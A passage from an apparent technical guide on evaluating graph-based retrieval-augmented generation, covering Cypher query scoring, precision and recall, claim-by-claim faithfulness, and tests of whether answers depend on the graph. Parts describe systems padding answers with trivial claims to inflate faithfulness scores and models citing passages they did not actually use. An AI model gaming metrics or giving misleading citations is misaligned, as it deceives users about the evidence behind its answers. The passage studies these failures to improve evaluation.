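Suppose the model forgets that directorships can end, and writes:

```
MATCH (:Person {name: 'Mara Keller'})-[:DIRECTS]->(c:Company)
      -[:SUPPLIES]->(:Company {name: 'Nordbau AG'})
RETURN c.name
```

The database returns Alder AG and Birch GmbH, so execution accuracy is 0. The reference query matches three nodes (Keller, Alder AG and Nordbau AG). The generated one matches those three and Birch GmbH, which gives a similarity of 3/4 = 0.75. Counted in relationships it is only 2/4 = 0.5, because the faulty query brings in two extra relationships with the one extra node. The table adds three other faulty queries:

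| Fault in the query | Result | Execution accuracy | Similarity, nodes | Similarity, relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the end date | Alder AG, Birch GmbH | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Ignores the suppliers | Alder AG | 1 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Also returns the start date | Alder AG, 2019 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverses the DIRECTS arrow | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The query that ignores the suppliers gets full marks for execution accuracy because Alder AG happens to be the only company that Keller directs today, but the similarity shows the omission. The query that also returns the start date scores 0 for execution accuracy, although the extra column would do no harm in a RAG system, where the language model reading the table can ignore it.

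The similarities in the table assume that the evaluator applies each query's WHERE condition before comparing the subgraphs. The definition in *CypherBench* seems to leave the condition out. Feng and colleagues define the subgraph as what the MATCH clause matches, and they group WHERE with the clauses that follow it. Read literally, their definition gives the query that ignores the end date a similarity of 1, because both queries match the same four nodes without the condition. Their examples also count nodes, but the dates in a property graph are often on the relationships. For questions about time, it is safer to apply the conditions first and count relationships.

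GPT-4o struggled with time-sensitive questions in tests by Feng and colleagues. Chen and colleagues later used a model to analyze failed queries and derive 14 rules for avoiding the errors. One rule covers start and end dates on relationships, because queries had compared these dates with today's date or treated a missing end date as if the relationship had never existed.

Together, the two measures help locate a fault. On CypherBench in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an execution accuracy of 61.58% and a similarity of 80.85%. It got almost no sorting questions right because it often returned the value it had sorted by as an extra column. In most of those cases, though, it had matched exactly the right subgraph. On another type of question, models matched the right subgraph but merged different entities that had the same name. Such merging would mislead a RAG system, because the answering model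 cannot restore an entity missing from the table.

Whether a query runs is a much weaker test than whether it returns the right result. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 93.52% of the queries that GPT-5.4-mini wrote without help ran, but only 63.42% returned the right result, a measure called execution accuracy. Their checks and repairs raised execution accuracy to 88.50%, the share of queries that ran to 99.83%, and the mean similarity from 0.775 to 0.933. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same repairs reached an execution accuracy of 94.68%. Most of GPT-5.4-mini's remaining errors were queries that ran but returned the wrong rows.

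Jaccard similarity does not distinguish extra facts from missing ones. When relationships are counted, the query that ignores the end date and the query that ignores the suppliers both score 0.5. The first retrieves all the necessary relationships and an equal number of unnecessary ones (precision 0.5, recall 1), while the second retrieves only half of the necessary relationships and no others (precision 1, recall 0.5). Reporting precision and recall separately shows this difference.

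### Retrieved facts and cited facts

Low precision does not always lead to a bad answer. The query that ignores the end date has higher precision than the walk that fetched six relationships (0.5 against 0.33), but it is more likely to produce a false answer. It gives the model two company names and no dates, so the model has no basis for rejecting Birch GmbH. The walk also returns Basel and Cedar SA, but it includes the end date, and a competent model can filter out the rest.

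Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues (2026), in *A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability*, measured how well a model does this filtering. They had GPT-5.4 generate 1,132 requirements in the style of DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, and stored the links between them, such as one requirement deriving from another, in a Neo4j graph. They then compared five systems on 296 questions, each asked three times. All five wrote answers with the same model and prompt, and differed only in retrieval. The plain system searched for texts similar in meaning to the question and passed the best five to the model. The graph system started from eight such texts, followed links for up to two steps and passed on as many as 15 texts.

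Each answer had to cite the identifiers of the requirements it relied on, so Akarsu and colleagues could calculate precision twice, for everything in the context and for the items that the answer cited. They did this with two different embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for the search, and also on 200 questions about linked Wikipedia paragraphs. These are the results for the graph system:

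| | Requirements, first embedding model | Requirements, second embedding model | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the context | 14.9 | 14.9 | 11.2 |
| Precision of the context | 0.120 | 0.129 | 0.227 |
| Items cited in the answer | 4.9 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Precision of the citations | 0.480 | 0.493 | 0.654 |

The graph walk filled the context with mostly irrelevant items, but the model did not use most of them. The graph system therefore had the lowest context precision in every setting, yet its citations scored best or tied for best overall. An agent with a graph tool scored higher on requirements questions of three or more steps with the first embedding model. The graph system's advantage came from recall, as its answers cited 68–74% of the needed items, compared with 46–65% for the plain system, because the walk reached items that the similarity search had missed.

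In the Wikipedia graph, links had connected only paragraphs that a question needed, which made those paragraphs too easy to find. Akarsu and colleagues added links between irrelevant paragraphs and ran the graph system again. The precision of its context fell from 0.23 to 0.14, but its citation F1, which combines precision and recall, fell by only 0.02 to 0.09 depending on the number of steps, and it still beat the plain system at every length.

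An answer can cite the right items and still be influenced by the rest of the context. On the requirements, one judge rated 74% of the graph system's answers to one-step questions as faithful, but only 40% of its answers to questions with three or more steps. Akarsu and colleagues suspect that the walk brings in requirements that contradict the question. This is weak evidence that the extra context does harm, because questions with more steps are also harder and the judges' verdicts were unstable.

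In *Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences*, two of the same researchers (Akarsu and Özdemir, 2026) report the same values of 0.12 to 0.23, but as citation precision. They conclude that the graph system cites every item it touches, 11 to 15 per answer. Those counts match the context sizes in the table above, so the researchers almost certainly confused the two precisions and scored the retrieved set as if the answer had cited all of it. On one-step questions about the requirements, this gives the graph system an F1 of 0.224, the lowest of the five systems. The other paper gives it 0.751, a tie for first place.

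*Universal Pathologies, Conditional Consequences* appears to be the older text, because it lacks the test with added links and a later round of judging. The higher figures are therefore probably a correction. Akarsu and Özdemir describe the 1,132 requirements as anonymised versions of confidential aerospace documents, but the other paper describes them as synthetic. This discrepancy does not affect the arithmetic, but it makes it harder to tell how far the results apply to real requirements.

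A developer needs both context precision and citation precision. Context precision shows how much irrelevant text the system processes, and citation precision shows how much of that text is presented to the user as evidence. An answer of "Alder AG" that cites only the two needed relationships has a citation precision of 1, even though the context precision was 0.33.

### Facts that were never in the graph

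Evidence recall can be low because the graph itself lacks the evidence. Han, Shomer and colleagues (2025), in *RAG vs. GraphRAG*, used GPT-4o-mini to extract graphs from the texts behind two public question sets, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The graphs contained only 65.8% of the answer entities for HotpotQA and 65.5% for Natural Questions. A retriever that returns only relationships from the graph could not have found the missing answers.

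They also measured how often the text of the reference answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved context:

| What the system retrieves | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Relationships only | 39.2% | 32.2% |
| Relationships and their source text | 69.8% | 61.5% |
| Text passages, without a graph | 88.6% | 86.7% |

For HotpotQA, about a third of the answers were missing from the graph before retrieval began. The retriever found about 60% of the rest (39.2 / 65.8), so extraction and retrieval were both serious problems. This breakdown is approximate because one figure counts entities and the other counts questions. Adding the source text helped because it contains names that extraction missed.

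Checking whether the retrieved context contains the answer's text is a crude test of retrieval. A context that contains only "Alder AG has its seat in Basel" would pass for the question about Keller, though it gives no reason to choose Alder AG. Results from Han and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. On HotpotQA, the global version of Microsoft's GraphRAG, which retrieves broad summaries, had the answer in its context as often as ordinary passage retrieval did (88.6%), but its answers had an F1 of 45.2%, compared with 60.0% for passage retrieval. The local version, which retrieves entities and their surroundings, had the answer in its context for 67.5% of questions, yet its F1 was 61.7%. The summaries may have mentioned the right name without the details that single it out, and the model may have already known some answers.

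To separate the two faults, an evaluator can list the evidence from the source documents and check how much of it is in the graph. This share is the graph's coverage. Recall against the sources is then a product:

```
recall against the sources = coverage × recall within the graph
```

If coverage is low, the extraction or the import needs work, and if recall within the graph is low, the retriever needs work. The list of evidence has to come from the sources, because evidence taken from the graph always has a coverage of 1.

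In the example, the true answer is "none", based on two facts: Keller left Birch GmbH in 2023 and Alder AG in 2024. The graph contains only the first fact, so coverage is 0.5. The retriever found that fact, so recall is 1 within the graph and 0.5 against the sources. Fetching more relationships would not raise recall against the sources, because the graph does not record that Keller left Alder AG.

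## Measuring faithfulness claim by claim

Even when the context contains all the necessary evidence, the model may state things that do not follow from it. To measure faithfulness, an evaluator usually splits the answer into claims, checks whether the context supports each one, and divides the number of supported claims by the total. The result depends on how finely the evaluator splits the answer, and on whether the claims are checked against the text the model read or the graph that text came from.

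### The formula and its two prompts

Es and colleagues use a language model for both steps. One prompt contains the question and the answer, and asks for one or more statements from each sentence of the answer. The question has to be there because a short answer such as "Alder AG" is not a statement on its own. Another prompt contains the context and the statements. For each statement, the model writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the context supports it. If S is the set of statements and V the set of supported ones, the score is:

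```
F = |V| / |S|
```

Human annotators preferred the higher-scoring answer 95% of the time when comparing an answer written with the context to one written without it. The current Ragas documentation page, *Faithfulness*, keeps the formula and offers a small, free classifier that can replace the language model in the checking step.

Suppose the model answers the question about Keller with "Alder AG and Birch GmbH". If we count one claim per relationship, this answer makes four claims. The table shows the results of checking them against the six relationships written out with all their dates, and then against the same text without the words "until 2023".

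| Claim | Text with the end date | Text without the end date |
|---|---|---|
| Keller directs Alder AG today. | supported | supported |
| Alder AG supplies Nordbau AG. | supported | supported |
| Keller directs Birch GmbH today. | not supported | supported |
| Birch GmbH supplies Nordbau AG. | supported | supported |
| **Faithfulness** | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1 |

### The text shown and the graph behind it

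Without the end date, the answer gets a perfect score even though the graph contradicts one of its claims. That claim counts as supported because, by convention, a directorship with no end date is ongoing. Losing evidence normally makes claims unsupported.

An evaluator therefore has to state whether a faithfulness score is measured against the text or the retrieved subgraph. The text is the right standard for judging the answering model, which cannot use a date missing from its input. The subgraph is the better standard for judging the whole system, since the user gets the same false answer whichever step lost the date. If the score against the text is higher, as it is here, serialisation has probably dropped or distorted something.

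A claim can also be supported by the graph but not by the text. Suppose the text lacks the end date and the model answers "Alder AG; she left Birch GmbH in 2023". The graph supports the date, but the model must have recalled or guessed it, which we can detect only by checking the answer against the text.

Nasir, Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *OntoKG-EQ*, built a program that separates such standards by testing the same condition against the whole graph, the observations that a finding lists as its support, and the evidence delivered to the reader. Each test returns positive, false or unknown. In a constructed case, they withheld the deciding observations from the delivered evidence, and the test against that evidence returned "unknown" even though the condition held in the graph.

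Nasir and colleagues also ran the program on 21 findings about listed companies in three demonstration datasets, and the delivered evidence was sufficient for 19. The other two concerned unusual market reactions to company announcements. Under the rule for these findings, either a large price movement or a jump in trading volume qualifies, but the evidence omitted the volume. After they fixed the omission, the evidence was sufficient for all 21. The sample is small and the market data are partly artificial, but the fault is ordinary, and a check against the graph alone would have missed it.

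If the system is an agent, the text shown includes everything the agent read during the run. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) reports that nodes an agent visited but did not cite can also influence its answers. An evaluator who keeps only the cited nodes may therefore mark supported claims as unsupported.

Systems also give the model different kinds of text, which makes their scores harder to compare. In the benchmark from *When to use Graphs in RAG*, the local version of Microsoft's GraphRAG provides tables, HippoRAG provides reasoning paths, and plain retrieval provides the original passages. The benchmark uses the same formula as Ragas, but only for creative tasks such as retelling a scene as a newspaper article. On the medical texts, the graph system LightRAG scored 78.8% and plain retrieval scored 35.9%. LightRAG's prompts were at least ten times as long, so they contained more text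 that might support a claim. But length cannot fully explain the gap, because the local version of Microsoft's GraphRAG also used long prompts and scored only 32.7%.

### Claims that are hard to check against a graph

Each of the following claims either uses only names and years that occur in the six relationships or counts those relationships. A checker that looks for matching words would accept most of them.

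| Claim | Do the six relationships support it? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Nordbau AG supplies Alder AG. | no | the direction of the relationship |
| Keller has directed Alder AG since 2021. | no | the directorship that the date belongs to |
| A company that Keller left in 2023 has its seat in Basel. | no | whether both facts concern the same company |
| Exactly three companies supply Nordbau AG. | only if the suppliers are complete | a count |
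| Keller directs only Alder AG. | only if the directorships are complete | the absence of other current posts |

The program preserves the direction of a relation when it writes "Alder AG supplies Nordbau AG". If it writes "SUPPLIES: Alder AG, Nordbau AG" instead, a judge has to guess which company is the supplier, and a guess based on the order of the names may be wrong.

Some tools score dates separately because they are a common problem. TempoEval's *Temporal Faithfulness* metric extracts the dates, durations and sequences from an answer and classifies each as supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted. A separate score is useful because one wrong date hardly changes the average score of a long answer.

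Omitting an end date is one way to claim more than the evidence supports. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models reference material that covered only some parts of a three-part question. Without an instruction to stay within the material, the models made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the parts it did not cover. Adding one sentence that told them to answer only from the material reduced these rates to 0% and 6%.

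The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations. For example, a model changed "Most programmes require 6.5", about a language test, to "the score needed is 6.5". In the parts that the material covered, between 2% and 19% of answers had an unsupported addition, depending on the model and the judge. The study has only 30 cases, all written by one person, but its results suggest that evaluators should look for lost qualifiers as well as invented facts once a model has been told to use only the context. A model can similarly change "Keller directed Birch GmbH until 2023" to "Keller directs Birch GmbH".

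Some claims join several relationships, and splitting them can lose the connection. The claim about Basel in the table could become "Keller left a company in 2023" and "a company has its seat in Basel". Both are supported, but the company in Basel is Alder AG and the one she left is Birch GmbH. The split has to preserve which company is meant, for example by producing "Birch GmbH has its seat in Basel", which a judge can then reject.

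No single relationship contains a count or a ranking, so the checker has to compute it. Nasir and colleagues did this for waiting times in England, using the official figures for August 2026. A healthcare provider meets the standard if at least 92% of its waiting patients' cases have been open for no more than 18 weeks. Their program added up the weekly counts for each of 532 providers and found that 91 met the standard and 441 did not. One other provider had no usable records, so the program returned "unknown" for it instead of treating the missing figures as zero.

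Small changes in wording can make such a count wrong. In the same data, 118 providers reached at least 90%, but only 117 exceeded it. A language model that judges the claim "118 providers exceeded 90%" would have to do the arithmetic and notice the difference between "at least" and "exceeded". Recomputing the number with a query is safer.

To support a claim with "only" or "none", the text must show that it leaves out nothing relevant, and the six lines do not show that they include all of Keller's directorships. If the program has queried the register for all of them, it could add a line such as "The register contains no other directorships for Mara Keller". The judge can then check the claim against that line, although the register itself may be incomplete or wrong.

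Nasir and colleagues apply a similar rule. Their program returns "false" only on the explicit assumption that the evidence it received is complete, and returns "unknown" when a necessary observation is missing. Similarly, a faithfulness evaluation that cannot establish that its evidence is complete can report claims about absence separately. Otherwise, one judge may accept every claim that uses "only" because nothing in the evidence contradicts it, while another rejects all such claims because nothing confirms them.

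### Matching claims to relationships

When the evidence comes from a graph, a program can check many claims without a judge. It turns the claim into a pattern and looks for a match. For the claim that Keller directs Birch GmbH today, the query could be:

```
MATCH (:Person {name: 'Mara Keller'})-[d:DIRECTS]->(:Company {name: 'Birch GmbH'})
WHERE d.until IS NULL
RETURN count(d) > 0 AS supported
```

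The database returns `false` because the directorship has an end date. This check handles direction, dates and counts exactly, and gives the same result every time. To test the answer against what the retriever fetched, the check should run on a copy of the retrieved subgraph. If it ran on the whole graph, it would also accept facts that the retriever missed and the model supplied from memory.

The difficulty is translating the claim into a query. "Keller runs Birch GmbH" has to become a query for a DIRECTS relationship without an end date, and a model that does this translation can get the query wrong. Some claims, such as "Keller is an experienced manager", have no counterpart in the graph. The evaluator can leave these to a judge but should still count them in the total, since they may be the ones that the answering model invented.

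Dong, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Graph Based RAG System Evaluation Framework*, match entities instead of whole relationships. Their method is meant for ordinary text, so it first has to build graphs:

1. A language model extracts triples from the answer and from the context.
2. The program turns every subject, relation and object into a node. It connects each subject to its relation and each relation to its object, at a cost of 0.1 per connection.
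3. It links entities in the answer to similar entities in the context. The cost of a link is 1 minus the similarity, and the similarity must be at least 0.7.
4. It counts the answer's entities from which a path with a total cost of at most 0.5 leads to some entity in the context. The score is their share of all entities in the answer.

A variant groups the combined graph into communities and measures the extent to which the answer's entities fall into the same communities as the context's entities. Two annotators rated a random 10% of the data, and Dong and colleagues describe both methods' correlation with the faithfulness ratings as moderate to high. However, the path method's faithfulness scores showed little correlation with those from Ragas.

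Entity matching can miss unsupported claims, as the example shows. The answer "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" mentions Keller, two of the suppliers and, through the question, Nordbau AG. All four occur in the context, so the answer scores 1 with or without the end date. "Nordbau AG supplies Alder AG" also scores 1.

The published algorithm can match even an invented company. Suppose the answer contains "Dorn KG supplies Nordbau AG" and the context never mentions Dorn KG. A path leads from Dorn KG through "supplies" to Nordbau AG in the answer, at a cost of 0.2, and then to the identical Nordbau AG in the context at no cost. The total is below 0.5, so Dorn KG counts as matched.

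Dong and colleagues also replaced the answers with reference answers or deliberately wrong ones, and the path method gave scores near 1 and near 0 respectively. The method can clearly recognise an answer about something else, but this is closer to a test of relevance than of faithfulness, where the harder errors involve the right entities in the wrong relation. Dong and colleagues suggest comparing whole triples in future work. A property graph already contains the context's relationships, so an evaluator only has to extract those in the answer and compare the two sets.

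### Classifying the answer's nodes

*KG-Guard* presents a detector for systems that answer with nodes from the graph, such as a list of companies. In the retrieved subgraph, the detector marks the nodes that the question mentions and the nodes that the model gave as answers, then adds a node for the question itself. A small neural network passes information along the subgraph's relationships and classifies each answer node as correct or hallucinated.

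These are the F1 scores for finding hallucinated nodes on three question sets, WebQSP, CWQ and PUGG, a Polish set based on Wikidata:

| Method | WebQSP | CWQ | PUGG |
|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Guard | 82.0 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5-mini as judge, with the answering model's reasoning | 59.2 | 84.2 | 81.2 |
| Calling every node hallucinated | 65.9 | 83.5 | 83.5 |

On CWQ and PUGG, KG-Guard's F1 is only 3.9 and 0.8 points higher than the F1 from calling every node hallucinated, because over 71% of the nodes were labelled as hallucinated. F1 understates KG-Guard's ability on these two datasets. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well a detector ranks hallucinated nodes above the others, was 94.2 and 90.0, compared with about 72 for calling every node hallucinated.

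The judge did badly on WebQSP because it missed more than half of the nodes labelled as hallucinated, although 85.3% of the nodes it flagged had that label. Some labels may be wrong, because Zhang and colleagues found errors in WebQSP. A judge loses points for accepting a right answer that the reference omits, whereas KG-Guard was trained on labels from the same source and could learn their peculiarities. With another answering system, the GPT-5-mini judge had the best average rank.

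The labels also measure correctness rather than faithfulness. A node counts as hallucinated if it is not in the reference answer, whatever the subgraph contains. If the reference answer to the question about Keller came from the sources and was "none", "Alder AG" would be labelled "hallucinated" even though all the retrieved evidence supports it. KG-Guard therefore learns which nodes look like wrong answers. It can't check a date, a count or a sentence about a node, and it skips responses where the model declined to answer.

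KG-Guard is more useful for improving answers. When the answering model received the list of nodes KG-Guard had flagged and tried again, the answers' F1 rose by 13.0 to 14.5 points, mostly after one attempt. However, each answering system needs its own trained detector, and therefore its own set of labelled answers.

### Computing the answer by query

Another option is to let the database produce the answer, so that no language model can misstate the evidence. *GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) uses a language model to extract triples from text and write a SPARQL query, but the query's result is the final answer. The database also returns a formula recording which statements it used and how it combined them.

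This record is called how-provenance. Suppose d stands for Keller's directorship at Alder AG, and two documents each report that Alder AG supplies Nordbau AG, as s₁ and s₂. The formula for "Alder AG" is then:

```
d ⊗ (s₁ ⊕ s₂)
```

The sign ⊗ means the answer needs both parts, and ⊕ means either part is enough. Each symbol links to a stored statement, which links to the words in the document it came from, so a user can trace the answer back to the text.

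El Amrani and Galárraga tried this on 400 questions from two public sets. The database returned an answer for 327, and for 311 of these the program could trace every statement back to the text. These rates are probably higher than they would be on new questions, because the model saw the expected answer and the supporting evidence when it built the graph and wrote the query.

A complete trace does not guarantee sound reasoning, even when the answer is correct. One question asked for the home country of a film's director. The answer, "India", was correct, but the cited text described the film as Indian, not the director. Another question asked when the publisher of the game Labyrinth ceased operating. The query returned the correct year, 1986, and the text supported both statements it used, but the query never checked that this company published the game. A person reading the traces could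 find both errors, but a correctness score would not reveal them because both answers were right.

An empty query result has no trace, because no statement in the graph produced it. One query about a man's father found nothing because the graph contained the father twice, under different identifiers, with the family relationship attached to one and the birth date to the other. El Amrani and Galárraga found the cause only by inspecting the graph and the query themselves. An answer of "none" about Keller would have the same problem.

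For property graphs, the method of Ganepola and colleagues can provide a similar record of the stored items each row came from. If a language model then turns the rows into prose, the prose needs a separate check, because the model can again add or distort information.

### How the split changes the score

The answer "Alder AG and Birch GmbH" contains one error, but its score depends on how many claims the evaluator counts:

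| Split | Claims | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The whole answer is one claim | 1 | 0 |
| One claim per company | 2 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| One claim per relationship | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| Directorships and their dates are separate | 6 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

The last row contains three claims about Birch GmbH. The claims that Keller has been a director there and that the company supplies Nordbau AG are supported, but the claim that she is still a director is not.

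The difference is just as large in real text. *Averaging Bias* (2026) used a language model to split over 10,000 sentences from summaries into claims, and got an average of 4.7 per sentence in one dataset and 5.0 in the other. One wrong detail therefore makes the whole sentence count as wrong if the evaluator counts sentences, but only about a fifth of it if the evaluator counts claims.

Models extract claims accurately, at least from ordinary prose. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 extracted claims. All but one were faithful to the original answer, 13 others needed surrounding text to make sense, and the model had missed only three claims. Deciding how finely to split an answer is harder. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of "James was born in 1998", which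 a bad split turns into "James was born" and "1998 exists". Both are trivially true, so checking them would not catch a wrong birth year.

Splitting claims can still help. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that its splitting method improved automated fact-checking on five test sets, by 0.2 points where the claims were already simple and by 25.8 points on complex scientific claims. It also reports that general-purpose splitting often divides claims too much and weakens qualifiers and references to sources. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that the benefit depends on the length of the input and on the model that checks the claims.

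A sensible way to split an answer from a property graph is to make each relationship one claim, including its dates and other properties. The number of claims then depends less on how the answer is worded. An evaluator comparing two systems should use the same prompt and model to split both systems' answers, and should also report the share of answers with no unsupported claims. That share doesn't depend on the number of claims, as long as the split loses no information.

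### Padding, different rules and refusals

A system can raise its faithfulness score by adding claims that are easy to support. If the answer also states that Cedar SA supplies Nordbau AG and that Alder AG has its seat in Basel, faithfulness rises from 3/4 to 5/6, although the error about Birch GmbH remains and the answer is less useful.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, studied the same weakness in scores that check claims against a reference source such as Wikipedia. Repeating "Biden is a human" ten times in a biography can earn a perfect score. Models that they trained to write obvious or repetitive text easily scored above 80%. Their remedy is to select claims before checking them. Each claim c gets a weight that depends on how surprising it is given H, a list of statements that are obvious for the topic, such as "Biden is a person":

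```
w(c) = −log P(c | H)
```

A claim that follows from H has a probability near 1 and a weight near 0. The program then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. This removes repeated and trivial claims. It would not remove Basel or Cedar SA, which are informative but irrelevant, unless the evaluator also uses the optional relevance filter.

Scores with the same name can follow different rules. DeepEval's *Faithfulness* counts a claim as truthful if it does not contradict the context, while Ragas requires the context to support it. "Cedar SA has its seat in Zurich" therefore passes in DeepEval but fails in Ragas. DeepEval's documentation also describes a true claim absent from the context as unfaithful, which contradicts its own rule. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports DeepEval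 scores between 0.893 and 0.902 for systems with retrieval, but 0.978 for a model with no context, because there was nothing to contradict.

A refusal such as "I don't know" makes no claim about Keller, so the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. If the splitting prompt instead produces the claim "the information is not available", a judge may find nothing in the context to support it and score the answer 0. Mohammadi saw this when scoring 20 responses with Ragas. All 20 scored below 1, including five he had judged free of unsupported claims. Ragas had marked admissions of missing information as unsupported, along with advice and calculations from the supplied figures.

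*MTRAG* (2025), a test set of conversations, handles refusals before computing faithfulness. A language model first detects, with over 97% accuracy, whether the response declines to answer. A refusal scores 1 if the question is unanswerable and 0 if answerable. An attempt to answer an unanswerable question scores 0. All other responses get the ordinary faithfulness score.

This rule can penalize a faithful model when the retriever fails. Suppose the graph contains Keller's directorships but the retriever returns only Alder AG's seat in Basel. A model that declines to answer has followed its context, yet it scores 0 if the test set marks the question as answerable from the graph. To measure faithfulness, the evaluator should decide whether a question is answerable from the context the model received.

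## Testing whether the answer depends on the graph

A faithfulness score measures whether the context supports an answer, not whether the model used the context. Suppose a model learned from an old press report that Mara Keller directs Alder AG. It could answer "Alder AG" without using the six relationships, and every claim would still count as supported because the relationships happen to match. But it would keep answering "Alder AG" after someone recorded Keller's departure in the graph, whereas a model that relied on the graph would change its answer.

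Reliance means that the model used the context, so its answer would change if the evidence did. Comparing the answer with the context can't establish this, because a model that ignored the context can give the same answer as one that used it. The evaluator has to run the system again with different evidence.

### Correct citations that the model did not use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also had a causal influence on it. For example, a model may state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and only then pick a retrieved document to cite. If that document names Berlin as the capital, the citation is correct but not faithful, and a reader can't tell that the model didn't need the document. Wallat and colleagues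 call this post-rationalization.

"Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions" (2024) tested whether Command R+, a model built to answer with citations, cites passages it did not use to produce its answer. The model first answered questions from five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a phrase that the model had given a citation for, added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. The phrase was usually only a few words long, such as "Emperor penguin", so adding it was not a good reason to cite the altered passage. Among the runs in which the phrase reappeared in the new answer (63–70% of the total), the model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when it was a random one, in 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else, and in 57% when the model had considered it relevant but had not cited it.

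Under one condition, planted phrases attracted citations 57% of the time, which Wallat and colleagues summarise as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized. That rate is not the share of ordinary citations whose sources the model had not used. A citation that moves also doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read the right passage and then chosen its citation by matching words.

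Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model said Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited the article about him. After the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. When they planted phrases in retrieved but uncited passages, the citation moved for 14.0% of claims on the question set that Wallat and colleagues had used, 9.1% and 14.8% on two other sets based on Wikipedia, and 2.9% on a set of web texts. Three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did no better.

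The fall from 57% to 14% doesn't show that models have improved, because the model, the choice of phrase and the counting rule all differed. Khan and Bhuyan also ran a control with the same context but without the planted phrase. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. Without the phrase, the model cited these passages 100% of the time, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. With the phrase, it cited them somewhere in its answer 79–90% of the time, so that rate isn't evidence that the phrase caused the citations. Tests that edit a graph need a similar control, since some answers change between runs even when the evidence stays the same.

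### Asking without the graph

The simplest way to test whether a model relies on the graph is to ask it the question with no context. If it still answers correctly, its correct answer with the graph is no evidence that it used the graph. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o correctly answered 90.4% of the questions in FreebaseQA without context. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) warns that published results can be too high because models can answer some questions without the graph.

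A model that answers a question correctly without the graph could also have answered from memory when it had the graph, but it may have used the graph instead. The test is therefore most useful for separating questions the model can answer alone from those it can't. If the model correctly answers a question from the second group when given the graph, that is good evidence that it relied on the graph. Questions in the first group need a further test.

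The wording of the prompt can distort the result. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models 125 questions about facts in Wikidata. Without any facts in the prompt, the models averaged an F1 of 0.299 when they could use their own knowledge, but 0.035 when instructed to answer only from the provided facts.

Canedo first used the strict prompt with the graph and the freer prompt without it, and concluded that the graph made answers worse on questions of three or four steps. When both runs used the strict prompt, the graph helped on questions of one to three steps and the result for four steps was inconclusive, so Canedo retracted the earlier finding. An evaluator should use the same prompt with and without the graph to measure what the graph adds to a system, but should let the model use its own knowledge when testing what it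 already knows.

### Replacing the names

Another test keeps the facts but replaces the names with invented ones. For example, Mara Keller, Nordbau AG and Alder AG could become Tova Lind, Velmark AG and Quist AG. The evaluator makes the same replacements in the question, the context and the reference answer. The model could not have learned about Tova Lind in training, so the answer "Quist AG" has to come from the context or a guess. If accuracy falls, the model probably answered some of the original questions from memory, although unfamiliar names may also be harder to process.

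*KG-LLM-Bench* (Markowitz, Galiya and colleagues, 2025) tried this with seven models on a graph of historical countries and found an overall difference of only 0.2%. But memory was of little use for its questions. Many asked for a count within a sample of 200 relationships, and knowing how many countries border France doesn't help if the sample contains only some of those borders. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary questions.

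*Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* (2025) reports a larger effect in conversations based on a knowledge graph. Replies were scored on how closely they kept to the supplied facts. Anonymising the names raised the score from 85.2 to 91.2 for one model and from 85.6 to 89.8 for another. This suggests that the models had mixed in some remembered facts when they saw the real names.

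### Removing or changing the deciding relationship

A more precise test is to edit a single fact. If the evaluator removes Keller's directorship at Alder AG from the context, the answer should change to "none", provided the list of directorships is treated as complete. A model that still answers "Alder AG" is using its memory or guessing among the suppliers.

The evaluator can also change the relationship instead of removing it:

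```
before: (Mara Keller)-[DIRECTS {since: 2019}]->(Alder AG)
after:  (Mara Keller)-[DIRECTS {since: 2019}]->(Cedar SA)
```

The answer should now be "Cedar SA". If the model gives that answer, it is stronger evidence that the model relies on the graph than a correct answer after a removal. A cautious model may answer "none" whenever it is unsure, but it is unlikely to name Cedar SA unless it has read the edited relationship.

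Here are four separate edits to the original context, with an imagined system's answer after each one. Before any edit, the system correctly answered "Alder AG".

| Edit | Expected answer | System's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Remove Keller's directorship at Alder AG | none | none |
| Move that directorship to Cedar SA | Cedar SA | Cedar SA |
| Remove the end date of her directorship at Birch GmbH | Alder AG and Birch GmbH | Alder AG |
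| Remove Alder AG's seat in Basel | Alder AG | Alder AG |

The edit to Basel is a control, because it should not change the answer. The other three should. To calculate the share of answers that change as they should, let a(q, G) be the system's answer to question q from evidence G, and let r be the reference answer. G′ is the edited evidence and r′ is the new reference answer, which must differ from r. The share is:

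```
                number of edits where a(q, G) = r and a(q, G′) = r′
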